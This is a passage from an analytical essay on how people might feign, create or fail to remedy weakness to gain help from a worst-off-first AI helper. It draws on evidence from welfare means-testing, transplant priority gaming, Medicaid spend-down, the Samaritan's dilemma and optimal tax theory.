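This sort of cheating is also hard to spot afterwards. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* contrasts need-based sharing among the Maasai of East Africa with systems in which people keep accounts, where cheating usually means leaving a debt unpaid. Under need-based sharing, the paper defines cheating as asking without need or refusing when able, and receiving more than one gives does not count as cheating. A worst-off-first AI would have the same difficulty, because someone who is really weak would also have a long record of receiving help.

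Indonesia provides the best test of whether people hide their possessions or actually do without them. Like many countries where most households pay no income tax, it allocates aid through a proxy-means test, in which officials record what households own and a formula predicts how poor they are. In 2015 the government surveyed 25 million households for this test. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, worked with the government to randomize the questionnaire across all 34 provinces. Each province asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms and, by a separate random draw, about either SIM cards or modern toilets. The formula was secret and ended up using none of these questions, but households had good reason to think it would use them.

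About six months later, a separate national survey reached some 290,000 households. Where the government had asked about televisions, 1.7 percentage points fewer households reported owning one. Only about 11 percent of households had a television, so this was a 15 percent fall. A real fall of that size within six months would have required television sales to drop by 61 percent. Retailers' sales figures, which covered 85 to 90 percent of the market, showed no drop, and Banerjee and colleagues could rule out one of more than about 4 percent. They conclude that changed answers accounted for at least 96 percent of the decline in reported ownership. A year later, the difference in reported ownership had disappeared.

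So these households hid power rather than giving it up, as the earlier calculations would predict. They hid it even in a survey that played no part in allocating aid, apparently because they did not trust the government to keep their answers out of aid decisions. A worst-off-first AI that checked people's claims against other records might find the same false answers in those records.

Answers about rooms, toilets and SIM cards did not change. Banerjee and colleagues tentatively suggest that people lied where lying was easy and useful. A television can be hidden under a tarpaulin, but an official walking through the house can count the rooms. When the team reconstructed the formula with the new questions added, denying ownership of a television raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.

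The result may not carry over to an AI that follows a rule as simple as "help whoever has least", which everyone would understand. Households could not work out how Indonesia's formula combined its 34 characteristics. Banerjee and colleagues expect simpler rules to distort behaviour more, and mention the charity GiveDirectly, which at first selected households by whether they had a thatched roof.

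People applying for aid sometimes overstate what they have. Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, compared what applicants to a Mexican anti-poverty programme reported with what officials found on home visits. According to figures from the paper that the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, 83 percent of car owners denied having a car, but 39 percent of applicants without a toilet claimed to have one, and 32 percent of those without tap water claimed to have it. Martinelli and Parker attributed the overstatement to embarrassment. They found that larger benefits led to more understatement and less overstatement.

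People may be less embarrassed to hide resources or feign incompetence when the helper is an AI. Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2026), in *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, measured stigma by how often welfare recipients did not report their benefits in a survey. They found less stigma where more of a recipient's peers took part in the programme and where others were less able to see who took part. An AI helper that everyone used in private would meet both conditions.

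### When the formula is known

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed poor households and used a computer program to give each family a score from 0 to 100 based on its answers. In urban areas, families scoring 47 or below were eligible for subsidised health insurance. The scoring formula was secret, but local officials received it some time after July 1997. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp break then appeared in the scores at the cutoff, with far more families just below it than just above.

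National household surveys that did not affect benefits showed no such break. In an earlier draft of the paper, from 2010, Camacho and Conover also tested whether a recession, a switch to poorer districts or the arithmetic of the formula could have caused the break, and found that none of them explained it.

Families reportedly hid belongings and even borrowed children for the interview, but the strongest evidence points to officials. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people in families whose answers were nearly identical to those of other families in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97 percent scored below the cutoff, compared with half of the respondents in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet all of them scored 31 and had the same supervisor and data-entry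 worker. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever was cheating had changed the answers and let the program calculate the scores. The break in scores at the cutoff was also larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which is consistent with politicians trading eligibility for votes.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had false scores, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. They do not rule out that households also lied, or that some of the three million were in real need.

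An AI helper could face the same problem if a guardian, an employer or a town hall supplied its information about Ana, who might then look weak without having done anything. Camacho and Conover's detection method would not work here, because it depends on false scores clustering at a cutoff. Under a worst-off-first rule, every step down the ranking brings some benefit, so false reports would be spread across the whole scale.

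In the country of Georgia, households seem to have manipulated their own welfare scores. The main welfare programme pays less as a household's score rises, with the largest drop at 65,000 points. First-round scores did not bunch around that point, but families can ask for a new assessment after a year. In *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that the share who did so jumped from about 10 percent just below 65,000 to about 30 percent just above it. No other cutoff had this effect, and reassessments started by the welfare agency showed no jump. Final scores bunched just below 65,000.

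Families can legitimately ask for a second assessment, and those just above the line have the most to gain from correcting an honest mistake. Their second reports are more suspicious. Compared with households that the agency had chosen to reassess, they were much less likely to report farm assets, especially livestock. Their land and buildings, which are harder to move or misreport, had not changed. McConnell and Millán-Quijano cannot tell whether the families had sold the animals or hidden them. Selling them would make this partly a case of destroying power.

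Households near the line lived on about 100 dollars a month in total, and those that responded to it were more rural and somewhat poorer than the rest. This fits the earlier calculation that temptation is strongest near the bottom. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that the manipulation cost at least a quarter of what the programme had first spent on this group.

### The cost of suspicion

If a designer responds to these figures by making the helper doubt people who look weak, people who really are weak lose power. Suppose Ben's β is 1, but the helper suspects he is pretending and treats it as 3. It offers him 19 options, and he picks the one he wants 13 percent of the time. His power is −1.61 bits, whereas two options would have given him 0.10. He therefore loses 1.71 bits because the helper doubts him. Ana loses less, 1.54 bits, when the helper believes her act and offers her 2 options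 instead of 19.

If few people cheat, even an accurate check can refuse more honest people than cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 people in 1,000 are feigning weakness, and a check catches 90 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the honest. It refuses 45 feigners and 95 people who need help. The Colombian and Georgian estimates measure how much help went to people who may not have qualified for it. A designer also needs to know how many eligible people a stricter check would have turned away, which those estimates don't measure.

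Honest people can lose out even if nobody accuses them of anything. In the reconstructed Indonesian formula, a household that admitted to owning a television was often 12 points less likely to qualify than if it had lied, and some of these households were poor, since possessions predict poverty only roughly. The Mexican applicants who claimed a toilet they did not have also made themselves look less needy than they were. Celhay and colleagues note that stigma keeps some people from taking up welfare, and a helper that treats every request as possible fraud is likely to add to that stigma.

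People who need more than an equal share have the most to lose when others cannot verify their claims. In the laboratory experiment *More Satisfaction, Less Equality*, pairs agreed on how to divide resources among themselves and a third person. When the third person needed more than an equal share, the pair was more likely to provide it if objective information confirmed the need. But when the third person's need was low and visible, some pairs used it as an excuse to keep more for themselves. In that case, the third person did better when nobody could verify the need and an even split seemed natural.

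Public opinion is a poor guide to how suspicious a helper should be. In an article on disability benefits in the United Kingdom, Johnson and Nettle argue that people are willing to help others but highly alert to signs of cheating. They think this alertness shapes popular ideas of how welfare should work, and that following those ideas does not necessarily produce the best policy.

Heitzig and Potham's own formula, by contrast, strongly favors treating apparent weakness as real. Suppose the helper treats Ana's competence as one more uncertain fact about the world, with a β of either 1 or 3, and must offer her either 2 options or 19. With the formula's parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty all set to 1, it offers her 2 unless it is at least 85 percent sure that she is pretending. Greater aversion to inequality would raise that threshold. The concern for very low power that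 leads the helper to put the weakest first also leads it to believe people who seem weak, which is what someone feigning weakness relies on.

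## Destroying one's own options

Even if Ana can't fool the helper by pretending to be weak, she can actually make herself weaker. How much this lowers her measured power depends mainly on whether she can undo it.

### Reversible and permanent losses

Suppose Ana can bring about any one of 16 outcomes immediately and with certainty, which gives her 4 bits of power. She then lends a friend the tools she needs for all of them, and would need five time steps to get the tools back. Heitzig and Potham's formula still counts every goal she could reach, but discounts each one for the delay. With γ = 0.99, each goal counts as 0.99⁵, or 0.951. Squaring that (ζ = 2) gives 0.904, so her power is log₂(16 × 0.904), only about 0.15 bits less than before.

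If she instead destroys the tools for eight outcomes and can never replace them, she loses one bit and is left with log₂ 8 = 3 bits. To lose as much through delay, she would have to put all 16 outcomes about 34 steps away. If she delayed only eight of them by five steps, she would lose 0.07 bits. She could not lose more than one bit by delaying those eight, however long the delay.

To score as much weaker, a person has to give up options permanently. Losing a professional licence with no way to requalify lowers the score far more than handing it in for a month, which barely changes it. Temporary tricks therefore gain little, but anyone still determined to look weak has a reason to choose the most damaging method. A measure that gave temporary sacrifices more weight would probably encourage more of them, though each would do less harm.

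The protection is weak between people who are nearly equal. If Ana has 20 sure outcomes and Ben has 19, she is only 0.07 bits ahead, and a five-step delay puts her behind. A worst-off-first helper would then give her the next indivisible gift, unless it looked far enough ahead to expect her to fetch her tools.

It also depends on γ. With γ = 0.9, a five-step delay to everything lowers a person's measured power by 1.52 bits, more than destroying half of their options does. Heitzig and Potham point out that a smaller γ puts the focus on goals people can attain soon. A helper with that focus would be easy to manipulate, since Ana could register as very weak by locking her tools away for a short time. The length of a time step also matters, because five steps could be five minutes or five years.

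### When refusal looks like inability

Ana may not need to destroy an option if she can persuade the helper that she will never use it. Her measured power depends on how the helper expects her to behave, so a goal adds nothing to it if the helper expects her never to take a step the goal requires, even if nothing prevents her from taking it.

Suppose a person can bring about any of four outcomes with certainty, but can reach two of them only by train. She never boards a train, and the AI system learns from her record that she wouldn't board one whatever she wanted. Her measured power falls from 2 bits to 1, just as it would if the trains stopped running.

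The helper's model of Ana can mix habit with deliberate choice, so the helper doesn't have to be certain that she acts from habit. Suppose her habits never put her on a train but always achieve the other two outcomes, and she makes no mistakes when she deliberates. If the helper thinks she acts from habit 90 percent of the time, each train outcome counts as 0.1² = 0.01, and her power is log₂ 2.02, or 1.01 bits. At 50 percent, her power is still only 1.32 bits.

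Unlike fumbling on purpose, refusing doesn't require faking a mistake, and many people refuse things sincerely. Someone who won't fly because of the climate, or won't work on a holy day, could be classed as weak without intending it. An AI system that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals can't easily tell a person who never wanted to go somewhere from one who wanted to and couldn't, so its designer has to decide how it estimates what people can do. If the system assumes that Ana can do what most people can, it will overlook a real phobia, but if it relies on her record, it will treat a refusal as an inability.

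Refusing still disadvantages Ana, because she has to keep it up for as long as the help depends on it and gets no use from the trains in the meantime. But she can change her mind and start using them, which she couldn't do if she had destroyed them.

### Heart transplants and the priority of devices

Heart transplant waiting lists offer an analogy for people actually making themselves worse off. In the United States, the patients most likely to die without a transplant are supposed to get priority, but the rules infer much of that risk from how doctors are treating them. A doctor can therefore raise a patient's priority by changing the treatment, or "treat your priority", as the blog post *gaming waiting list for heart transplant* (2016) puts it.

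In October 2018 the national transplant network replaced three priority tiers with six. Patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a catheter that inflates and deflates in the main artery to help the heart, could now qualify for status 2, the second highest. Those with a durable left ventricular assist device (LVAD), a surgically implanted pump, usually got status 4.

Balloon pumps then became much more common. *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023), a briefing for the network's board, reports that the share of recipients who had one at transplant rose from 13 to nearly 40 percent. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis that found a rise from 7.0 to 24.9 percent. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Colvin, Smith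 and colleagues) reports that patients supported only by a balloon pump or only by ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, received 8.8 percent of transplants in 2017 and 33.1 percent in 2019.

These figures overstate the change in treatment, because the new priority would have raised them even if no doctor had done anything differently. Suppose 100 patients are waiting, 10 of them with a pump, and 40 hearts arrive. If pumps don't affect priority, about 4 recipients, or 10 percent, will have a pump. If pump patients go first, all 10 get hearts and make up 25 percent of recipients, even though the number of patients with pumps hasn't changed.

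Records of new listings avoid most of this problem. *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy*, a conference abstract, compares 1,567 candidates from after the change with 1,606 from before it. It sorts the earlier group into the new tiers, so relabelling cannot explain the difference. The share of candidates in Status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected. The share of listings that relied on a balloon pump rose by only 4 points, while the share that relied on an exception request, in which a centre argues for a higher tier than the criteria assign, rose by 12. Much of the early response therefore consisted of exception requests, which do not physically affect the patient.

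Doctors had innocent reasons to use more balloon pumps, but these probably don't explain the whole increase. Carmack notes that the pump is relatively cheap, easy to insert, and suited to emergencies and patients whom drugs can't stabilise. If these were the only reasons, patients with pumps should have stayed about as sick as before. When the network designed the tiers in 2016, their death rate on the waiting list was comparable to that of other status 2 patients, but after 2018 it moved closer to the rate for status 3. The pump had been a reasonable sign of danger until it was used to determine who got a heart. Commenters had warned about this in 2016.

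Balloon pumps generally don't help people with certain heart conditions, including restrictive cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle is too stiff to fill properly. Yet a registry study of such patients, *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, found that most were in the fourth tier when they joined the list but tended to be in the second by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps. Their doctors may have been correcting an unfairness, since ranking patients by the devices they use disadvantages those whom devices don't suit. The evidence for the pump is also weak in other patients. *Time to rethink the prioritization of IABP patients in heart allocation systems* (2025) reviews large randomised trials that found no survival benefit in patients whose hearts were failing after a heart attack, though most people waiting for a transplant have other conditions.

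None of these comparisons can reveal a doctor's motive. The 2018 rules took effect at all American centres at once, leaving no unaffected centres for comparison. Research on the older three-tier system came closer by comparing centres with one another. According to Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study*, a news report on that research, centres differed widely in how often they potentially overtreated candidates, and matching similar patients did not shrink the differences. Potential overtreatment was more common where more centres competed. Candidates at the most aggressive centres waited a median of 146 days for a heart, compared with 412 at the least aggressive, and more of them survived.

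A patient can thus gain from an unnecessary device, as Ana did when she destroyed units to win an indivisible gift. Anagnostides and colleagues mention bleeding and poor blood supply to the abdominal organs among the device's risks. Still, the damage does not show up in survival after transplant. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support* (2026) found that about 95 percent of recipients were alive after 90 days in both 2019 and 2024.

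Other patients were probably harmed more. Colvin and colleagues report that transplants in patients supported only by an LVAD fell from 1,288 in 2016 to 600 in 2024, and they share the concern that such patients may wait too long. But in *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, deaths among high-urgency candidates fell from 19 to 7 percent after the change, and their time on the list fell from 71 to 19 days. Part of this improvement could come from healthier people entering the high-urgency tiers.

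Under tighter network rules in force since September 2025, a centre must usually show that drugs to strengthen the heartbeat have failed before a patient with a balloon pump qualifies for status 2. To keep the patient at that status, it must show every 14 days that an attempt to wean them off the pump has failed. Carmack reports that of 2,206 earlier status 2 listings with a balloon pump, between 65 and 83 percent had no record of the drug treatment now required. The old rules did not require it, so the missing records do not make all of those listings suspect. The new rules still leave an incentive problem, because the patient benefits if the drugs or the weaning fail.

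The same requirements cover other pumps that doctors thread through a blood vessel, because the committee expected centres to switch devices, as they were already doing. In 2024, 974 adult recipients had only an Impella, a small pump of this kind, and 716 had only a balloon pump. The committee did not extend the requirements to surgical devices such as artificial hearts, because it judged these too invasive for anyone to use to move up the list. Having to sacrifice a lot does deter people, but Ana's calculations suggest that it is not enough when the reward is large.

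Another reform makes the treatment that looks less urgent more attractive. In June 2025 the national network approved a higher status for patients who have lived with an LVAD for a long time (OPTN, 2025). The network has deferred a plan to replace the tiers with a continuous score. Such a score would remove the large jump in priority that a small change in treatment can bring, but as Anagnostides and colleagues point out, it could still reward unnecessary treatment if using a device raised a patient's score.

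### Intensive care and liver transplants

In the 2009 blog post *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market (by Jason Snyder)*, an economist recalls surgeons objecting that "no one chooses to become sick", but a hospital can choose where to put a patient. Until March 2002, a liver patient in intensive care went ahead of everyone else in the area, however sick that patient was. A new rule then ranked patients by their MELD score, which uses three blood tests to estimate the risk of death without a transplant.

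Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared the 5,221 transplants in the year before the reform with the 5,368 in the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 to 13.4 percent. Recipients became sicker on average, with their mean MELD score rising from 18.3 to 20.0, so better health cannot explain the fall.

A nationwide change in medical practice might explain it, so Snyder compares areas with and without competing hospitals. A hospital with no local rival had less to gain from moving its patients up the list.

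| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score of those in intensive care, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD score of those in intensive care, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Before the reform, competing centres used intensive care about twice as often as centres without competitors, and for healthier patients. Most of the gap closed once intensive care no longer brought priority. Each additional centre in an area was associated with a further drop of 3.6 percentage points in intensive care use, and the estimate stayed between 3.3 and 4.8 when Snyder allowed for local trends, the scarcity of livers and other differences. The result for MELD scores is less firm because it loses statistical significance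 in some versions of the analysis. An innocent explanation of both patterns would need some other reason for areas with more centres to change their use of intensive care in the same month as the reform.

Snyder found no sign that the sickest patients had lost out. Competing centres seem to have moved their own sickest patients up, so their efforts largely cancelled each other out, much as in the race to the bottom, and wasted intensive care.

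It is less clear that anyone's condition actually got worse. One case of feigned weakness ended in a 2 million dollar fine for the University of Illinois. Patients who were supposedly in intensive care reportedly spent weekends at home, and one was at a restaurant when a liver became available. Snyder's data record only whether a patient was in intensive care, so they cannot be used to distinguish needless treatment from treatment that patients mostly did not receive.

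### Spending down savings to qualify for care

People can also make themselves poorer to pass a means test. In the United States, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for nursing-home care only when a person has few savings left. Spending money to get below the savings limit is called spending down.

Suppose a widow has 100,000 dollars, the test lets her keep 2,000, and care costs 10,000 a month. If she does nothing, she pays for almost ten months and the programme pays after that. If she gives 98,000 to her daughter beforehand and the test ignores gifts, the programme pays from the start. After a long stay, she has 2,000 dollars either way, so she is better off getting rid of her savings first if she gets any satisfaction from giving the money away or from spending it on something like a cruise.

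Uncertainty makes giving money away less tempting. If she has a one-in-three chance of a long stay and otherwise needs no care, there is a two-in-three chance that she will miss any dollar she gives away. Giving makes sense only if a dollar in her daughter's hands is worth more than about 67 cents to her. Medicaid also checks for gifts made in the five years before an application and can delay coverage if it finds any, so she has to decide earlier, when she knows less about her future health. If the chance of a long stay looks like one in ten at that point, the threshold rises to 90 cents.

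A gift to a relative may not be a real loss of power. If a widow gives money to her daughter, who would return it on request, the widow can still get whatever it would buy, after a short delay. A helper using Heitzig and Potham's measure would count that money almost in full, provided it predicted the daughter's behaviour correctly, while a test of legal ownership would not count it. Neither measure would count money the widow had spent on a cruise.

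Nursing homes are expensive enough to exhaust most people's savings without any planning, so low savings at the time of application are weak evidence that someone gave up money to qualify. Records of gifts are more informative, although people in failing health often give things to their children for other reasons. A more convincing study would follow similar people before and after a change in the rules, such as a longer period of checks on gifts, and compare them with people the change did not affect. If only the affected group began giving earlier, the means test was probably influencing their gifts. Before counting a gift as destroyed power, researchers would still need to know whether the giver could get the money back.

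## Not building power: moral hazard and the Samaritan's dilemma

Even if Ana and Ben don't hide or destroy anything, they can still end up weaker than they need to be. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care or make less effort because someone else bears part of the cost. Under a worst-off-first AI, people may put less effort into gaining power, such as by learning a trade or building up savings.

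Suppose Ana and Ben have 4 units each. Either can build 6 more, but the effort is as bad for them as losing 4 units. Their AI helper has 10 units to give away. It follows leximin as before, counting units but not effort. If both build, the helper brings each from 10 to 15, which is 11 after subtracting the effort. If neither builds, both end with 9. If only Ana builds, the helper gives her 2 units and Ben 8, so both end with 12, but Ana's 12 is 8 after subtracting her effort.

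| After subtracting effort | Ben builds | Ben doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Ana builds | Ana 11, Ben 11 | Ana 8, Ben 12 |
| Ana doesn't build | Ana 12, Ben 8 | Ana 9, Ben 9 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana is 1 unit better off if she doesn't build, and the same is true for Ben. So neither builds, although both would prefer that both did. Situations with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

This happens because levelling shares out whatever Ana builds. Her 6 units raise the common level by 3, which is too little to make up for her effort. The problem is worse in larger groups, as it is with skills that people let lapse. Among *n* people who all still receive some help, a builder keeps only 1/*n* of what they build.

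The loss is larger by the helper's measure, which counts only power, than by Ana and Ben's own, which also counts effort. Each of them falls from 15 units of power to 9 but saves 4 units of effort, so each is only 2 units worse off overall. If the helper instead gave each of them a fixed 5 units, building would bring Ana 6 units for an effort of 4, whatever Ben did. The same is true for Ben, so both would build and end with 15.

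If the helper can only add to what people have, it can take back no more than the help it would have given, so a large enough project can still be worthwhile. Suppose Ben stays at 4 and Ana can build any amount, but the effort of building each unit is as bad for her as losing two thirds of a unit. She keeps half of the first 10 units, because each one reduces her help by half a unit. Beyond that, she receives no help and keeps everything she adds. Building therefore leaves her better off only if she can add more than 15 units. If the helper could also take from Ana to give to Ben, she would keep only half of anything she built, and no project requiring that much effort per unit would be worthwhile.

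Ana and Ben might escape the dilemma if they face it repeatedly. Suppose units last for one round, and each of them builds as long as the other has always done so. If Ana stopped, she would gain 1 unit now and lose 2 in every later round, so she keeps building if she values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. In a very large group, that threshold rises to two thirds, and everyone would have to notice when one person stopped building and then stop too, which is hard to imagine in a city.

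### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan, in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025), looked at the problem from the helper's side. A Samaritan chooses whether to help, and a potential recipient chooses whether to work. Buchanan distinguished an active and a passive version of the dilemma, which differ in which result the Samaritan prefers most. The table ranks the four possible results for each person, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

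| Result | Samaritan, active version | Samaritan, passive version | Recipient, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, and the recipient works | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Help, and the recipient doesn't work | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| No help, and the recipient works | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| No help, and the recipient doesn't work | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the active version, the Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does, so the recipient stops working. In the passive version, the Samaritan would rather not help someone who works, but would still rather help an idle person than leave them with nothing. This version has two stable outcomes, and whoever commits first gets the one they prefer. If the recipient stops working first, the Samaritan helps, but if the Samaritan rules out helping first, the recipient works.

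A worst-off-first AI with help to spare faces the active version of the dilemma, since more help always raises Ana's level. If other people could use the help, the AI's position is closer to the passive version. The lowest level would be higher if Ana built power and the help went to others, but once she has failed to build it, giving her the help raises the lowest level.

To get out of the dilemma, a Samaritan has to accept a worse result now for better behaviour later. Economists usually cite the dilemma to show how help harms the people who receive it, but according to an article on its history in ProMarket, Buchanan was also writing about inequality, individual responsibility and the "strategic courage" to make that trade. According to *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025), his remedies included an ethic of responsibility and institutions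 that keep helpers from getting personally involved.

Many economists have assumed that the Samaritan helps out of altruism, but Buchanan did not specify a motive. When Dughera and Marciano added altruism to the original model in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* (2023), they found that it could not account for the dilemma by itself. They also had to include the Samaritan's displeasure at helping someone who gives nothing back. In their model, more altruistic Samaritans were less likely to show strategic courage.

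Heitzig and Potham's formula for aggregate power has no term for this displeasure, since it does not account for how people became weak. A designer could add one, but would first have to decide the moral question of whether people who chose not to build power deserve less help.

### Deciding after the need appears

A helper that follows maximin can't get Ana to build just by announcing that it will give her and Ben 5 units each, whatever they do. If they believed this, both would build. But suppose Ana doesn't build and Ben does, leaving them at 4 and 10. Keeping to the announcement would leave Ana with 9, while levelling would give both of them 12, so a helper that still follows maximin will level. Ana can work this out in advance, so the announcement gives her no reason to build.

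*Altruism and Time Consistency: The Economics of Fait Accompli* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) analyses this timing problem for pairs whose concerns overlap, such as two relatives, a welfare office and its client, or two units of one organisation. It shows that one side can free-ride on the other's concern by first creating a need that the other then has to respond to, and that the result can be wasteful.

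Saving for later shows where the waste comes from. Suppose Ana has 12 units to live on for two years. A relative will have 12 units in the second year and cares equally about Ana's spending and their own. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so Ana ranks her plans by multiplying the two years' amounts together. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Lindbeck and Weibull.)

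| Plan | Ana, year 1 | Ana, year 2 | Product for Ana | Relative, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana spends everything, and the relative shares | 12 | 6 | 72 | 6 |
| Ana saves 3, and the relative gives 5.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 76.5 | 6.5 |
| Ana saves 3, and the relative then decides | 9 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 7.5 |

Both would prefer the second plan to the first. But once Ana has saved 3 units, the relative will want to even things out and give only 4.5 instead of 5.5. Ana would then be worse off than if she had saved nothing, so she spends everything. The relative cannot promise Ana that she will gain by saving, just as the AI helper cannot promise her that she won't gain by being idle.

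Lindbeck and Weibull suggest that compulsory social security can reduce this kind of free-riding, because it makes people save whether or not they expect a rescue. They also connect the problem to the economist János Kornai's idea of soft budget constraints, where an organisation can overspend because it expects someone to cover its losses.

An AI system can face this problem too. Heitzig and Potham's AI evaluates its options afresh in every situation, and their formula wouldn't hold it to an earlier announcement. A designer would have to add a way to make a refusal or a fixed schedule credible.

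*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a related danger in helpers that cannot refuse. In the model, people choose whether to let an AI that can only cooperate act for them. The AI enables cooperation between people who would otherwise distrust each other, but selfish people can see the restriction and exploit it. Over time, the share of people willing to cooperate falls until nobody wants the AI. If people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI that person uses, there is also a stable outcome without exploitation. The AI in this model does not prioritize the worst-off, so the model supports only the general point that others can exploit a visible inability to refuse.

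### How much levelling a far-sighted planner would choose

A helper that can commit itself and knows how people will respond could choose to close only part of the gap between Ana and Ben. If it closes slightly less than two thirds, Ana keeps a little over 4 of the 6 units she builds, which covers her effort.

The partial rule can be better even for someone who cannot build at all. Suppose Ben is too ill to add anything. Under full levelling, Ana doesn't build and both end with 9. Under the partial rule, she builds and ends with about 13, while Ben gets about 11. A maximin planner that anticipates Ana's response therefore leaves some inequality for Ben's sake. In a very large group, it could close only about a third of each gap before people like Ana stopped building, because they would get back almost none of what the helper shared out.

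Tax theory has a general version of this argument. Imagine a planner that taxes all income at one rate *t* and divides the revenue equally. The poorest people earn nothing and live entirely on their share, so a maximin planner simply raises as much revenue as it can. How much that is depends on the elasticity *e*, which is the percentage by which income falls when the share that people keep falls by 1 percent. With a constant elasticity, income is

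z = z₀(1 − t)^e,

where z₀ is what people would earn without the tax. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, a simulation study of taxation, used this curve to estimate how people respond. Revenue is then t × z₀(1 − t)^e. Its derivative with respect to *t* is

z₀(1 − t)^(e−1) × [(1 − t) − et],

which is zero when 1 − t = et, so

t = 1/(1 + e).

The best tax rate is 80 percent if the elasticity is 0.25, a common mid-range assumption. It would be 91 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and 50 percent at 1. The next table shows why the planner stops at 80 percent. Both amounts in the table are shares of what people would earn without the tax.

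| Tax rate | Income earned | Revenue for sharing out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 42% |
| 80% | 67% | 53% |
| 95% | 47% | 45% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula rests on strong assumptions. Everyone responds with the same elasticity, receiving the transfer does not itself make people work less, and the poorest earn nothing at any tax rate. The planner can see everyone's income and spends all the revenue on transfers. The elasticity also has to stay the same at tax rates far higher than any at which people have measured it. The last row of the table follows from the shape of the curve, but real people would probably still learn and build some things for their own sake.

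The planner must also commit to the 80 percent rate. Once people have earned their incomes expecting that rate, the planner could give the poorest a quarter more by taking everything. If people expect that, they earn as if the rate were 100 percent, so the 80 percent answer is no use to a helper with the timing problem that Lindbeck and Weibull described.

Letting the rate vary with income does not necessarily make things easier for people near the bottom. Zheng and colleagues set out a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. If the planner cares only about the very poorest, the rate at a given income is 1/(1 + αe), where e is the elasticity and α is the income multiplied by the density of people earning it, divided by the share of people earning more. With an elasticity of 0.25, the rate is 89 percent where α is 0.5 and 67 percent where α is 2. Since α is close to zero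 at very low incomes, the planner withdraws help fastest there. A high rate on low incomes discourages only the few people who earn them, but it collects money from everyone who earns more. The formula leaves out the decision about whether to work at all, which is often the important one for people with few prospects.

### How strongly people respond

Disability insurance is a close human analogy, because people generally lose it if they earn much. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) studied the main federal programme in the United States. They compared applicants assigned to stricter and more lenient examiners, whom applicants don't choose. For about 23 percent of applicants, the decision depended on which examiner they got. Among them, receiving benefits lowered employment two years later by 28 percentage points. The effect was close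 to zero for people with the most severe impairments and about 50 points for those with the least severe.

So the response is strong among people who can build power and almost absent among those who can't. A worst-off-first AI would ideally treat the two groups differently, but even the programme's examiners, who are trained to tell them apart, disagree about almost a quarter of applicants. The study does not separate people who avoided work to keep their benefits from people who worked less because they had more money.

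Guaranteed income isolates the effect of having more money, because recipients keep the payment however much they earn. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 people on low incomes 1,000 dollars a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people 50 dollars a month. The larger payment reduced labour market participation by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' yearly income fell by about 1,500 dollars relative to the comparison group, or about 13 cents for each extra dollar they received.

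Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The study found no clear increase in education or training overall, though younger recipients may have studied more. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes people will use help to build power once they have some security.

Other studies disagree about how much unconditional money reduces work. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) estimates from lottery winners that an extra dollar reduces earnings by about 50 cents. The German Institute for Economic Research (2025) found no fall in working hours in a pilot that paid 1,200 euros a month for three years, though only just over a hundred people received the money.

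Earning more did not reduce any of these payments, so they gave no one a reason to stay poor. A worst-off-first AI would add that reason to any effect of the help itself, so the guaranteed-income figures are more likely to understate the response than overstate it. The disability figure may overstate it, because it comes from people who had already applied for a benefit that depends on not working much, and they may be unusually ready to stop working. None of these figures can be turned into an elasticity of power, because power includes skills, contacts and health as well as earnings.

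### Simulated taxpayers who learned to alternate

Zheng and colleagues' AI Economist is an early example of an AI planner whose subjects could respond to it, unlike the simulated people in the studies of AI help described earlier. Four simulated agents gathered wood and stone in a small grid world, traded them, and built houses for coins. The most skilled earned 22.2 coins per house and the least skilled 11.3. They learned by trial and error to get as much as they could from their coins while limiting their labour. The planner set income taxes for ten periods in each run and divided the revenue equally. It could observe what the agents owned, but not their skills or how hard they worked.

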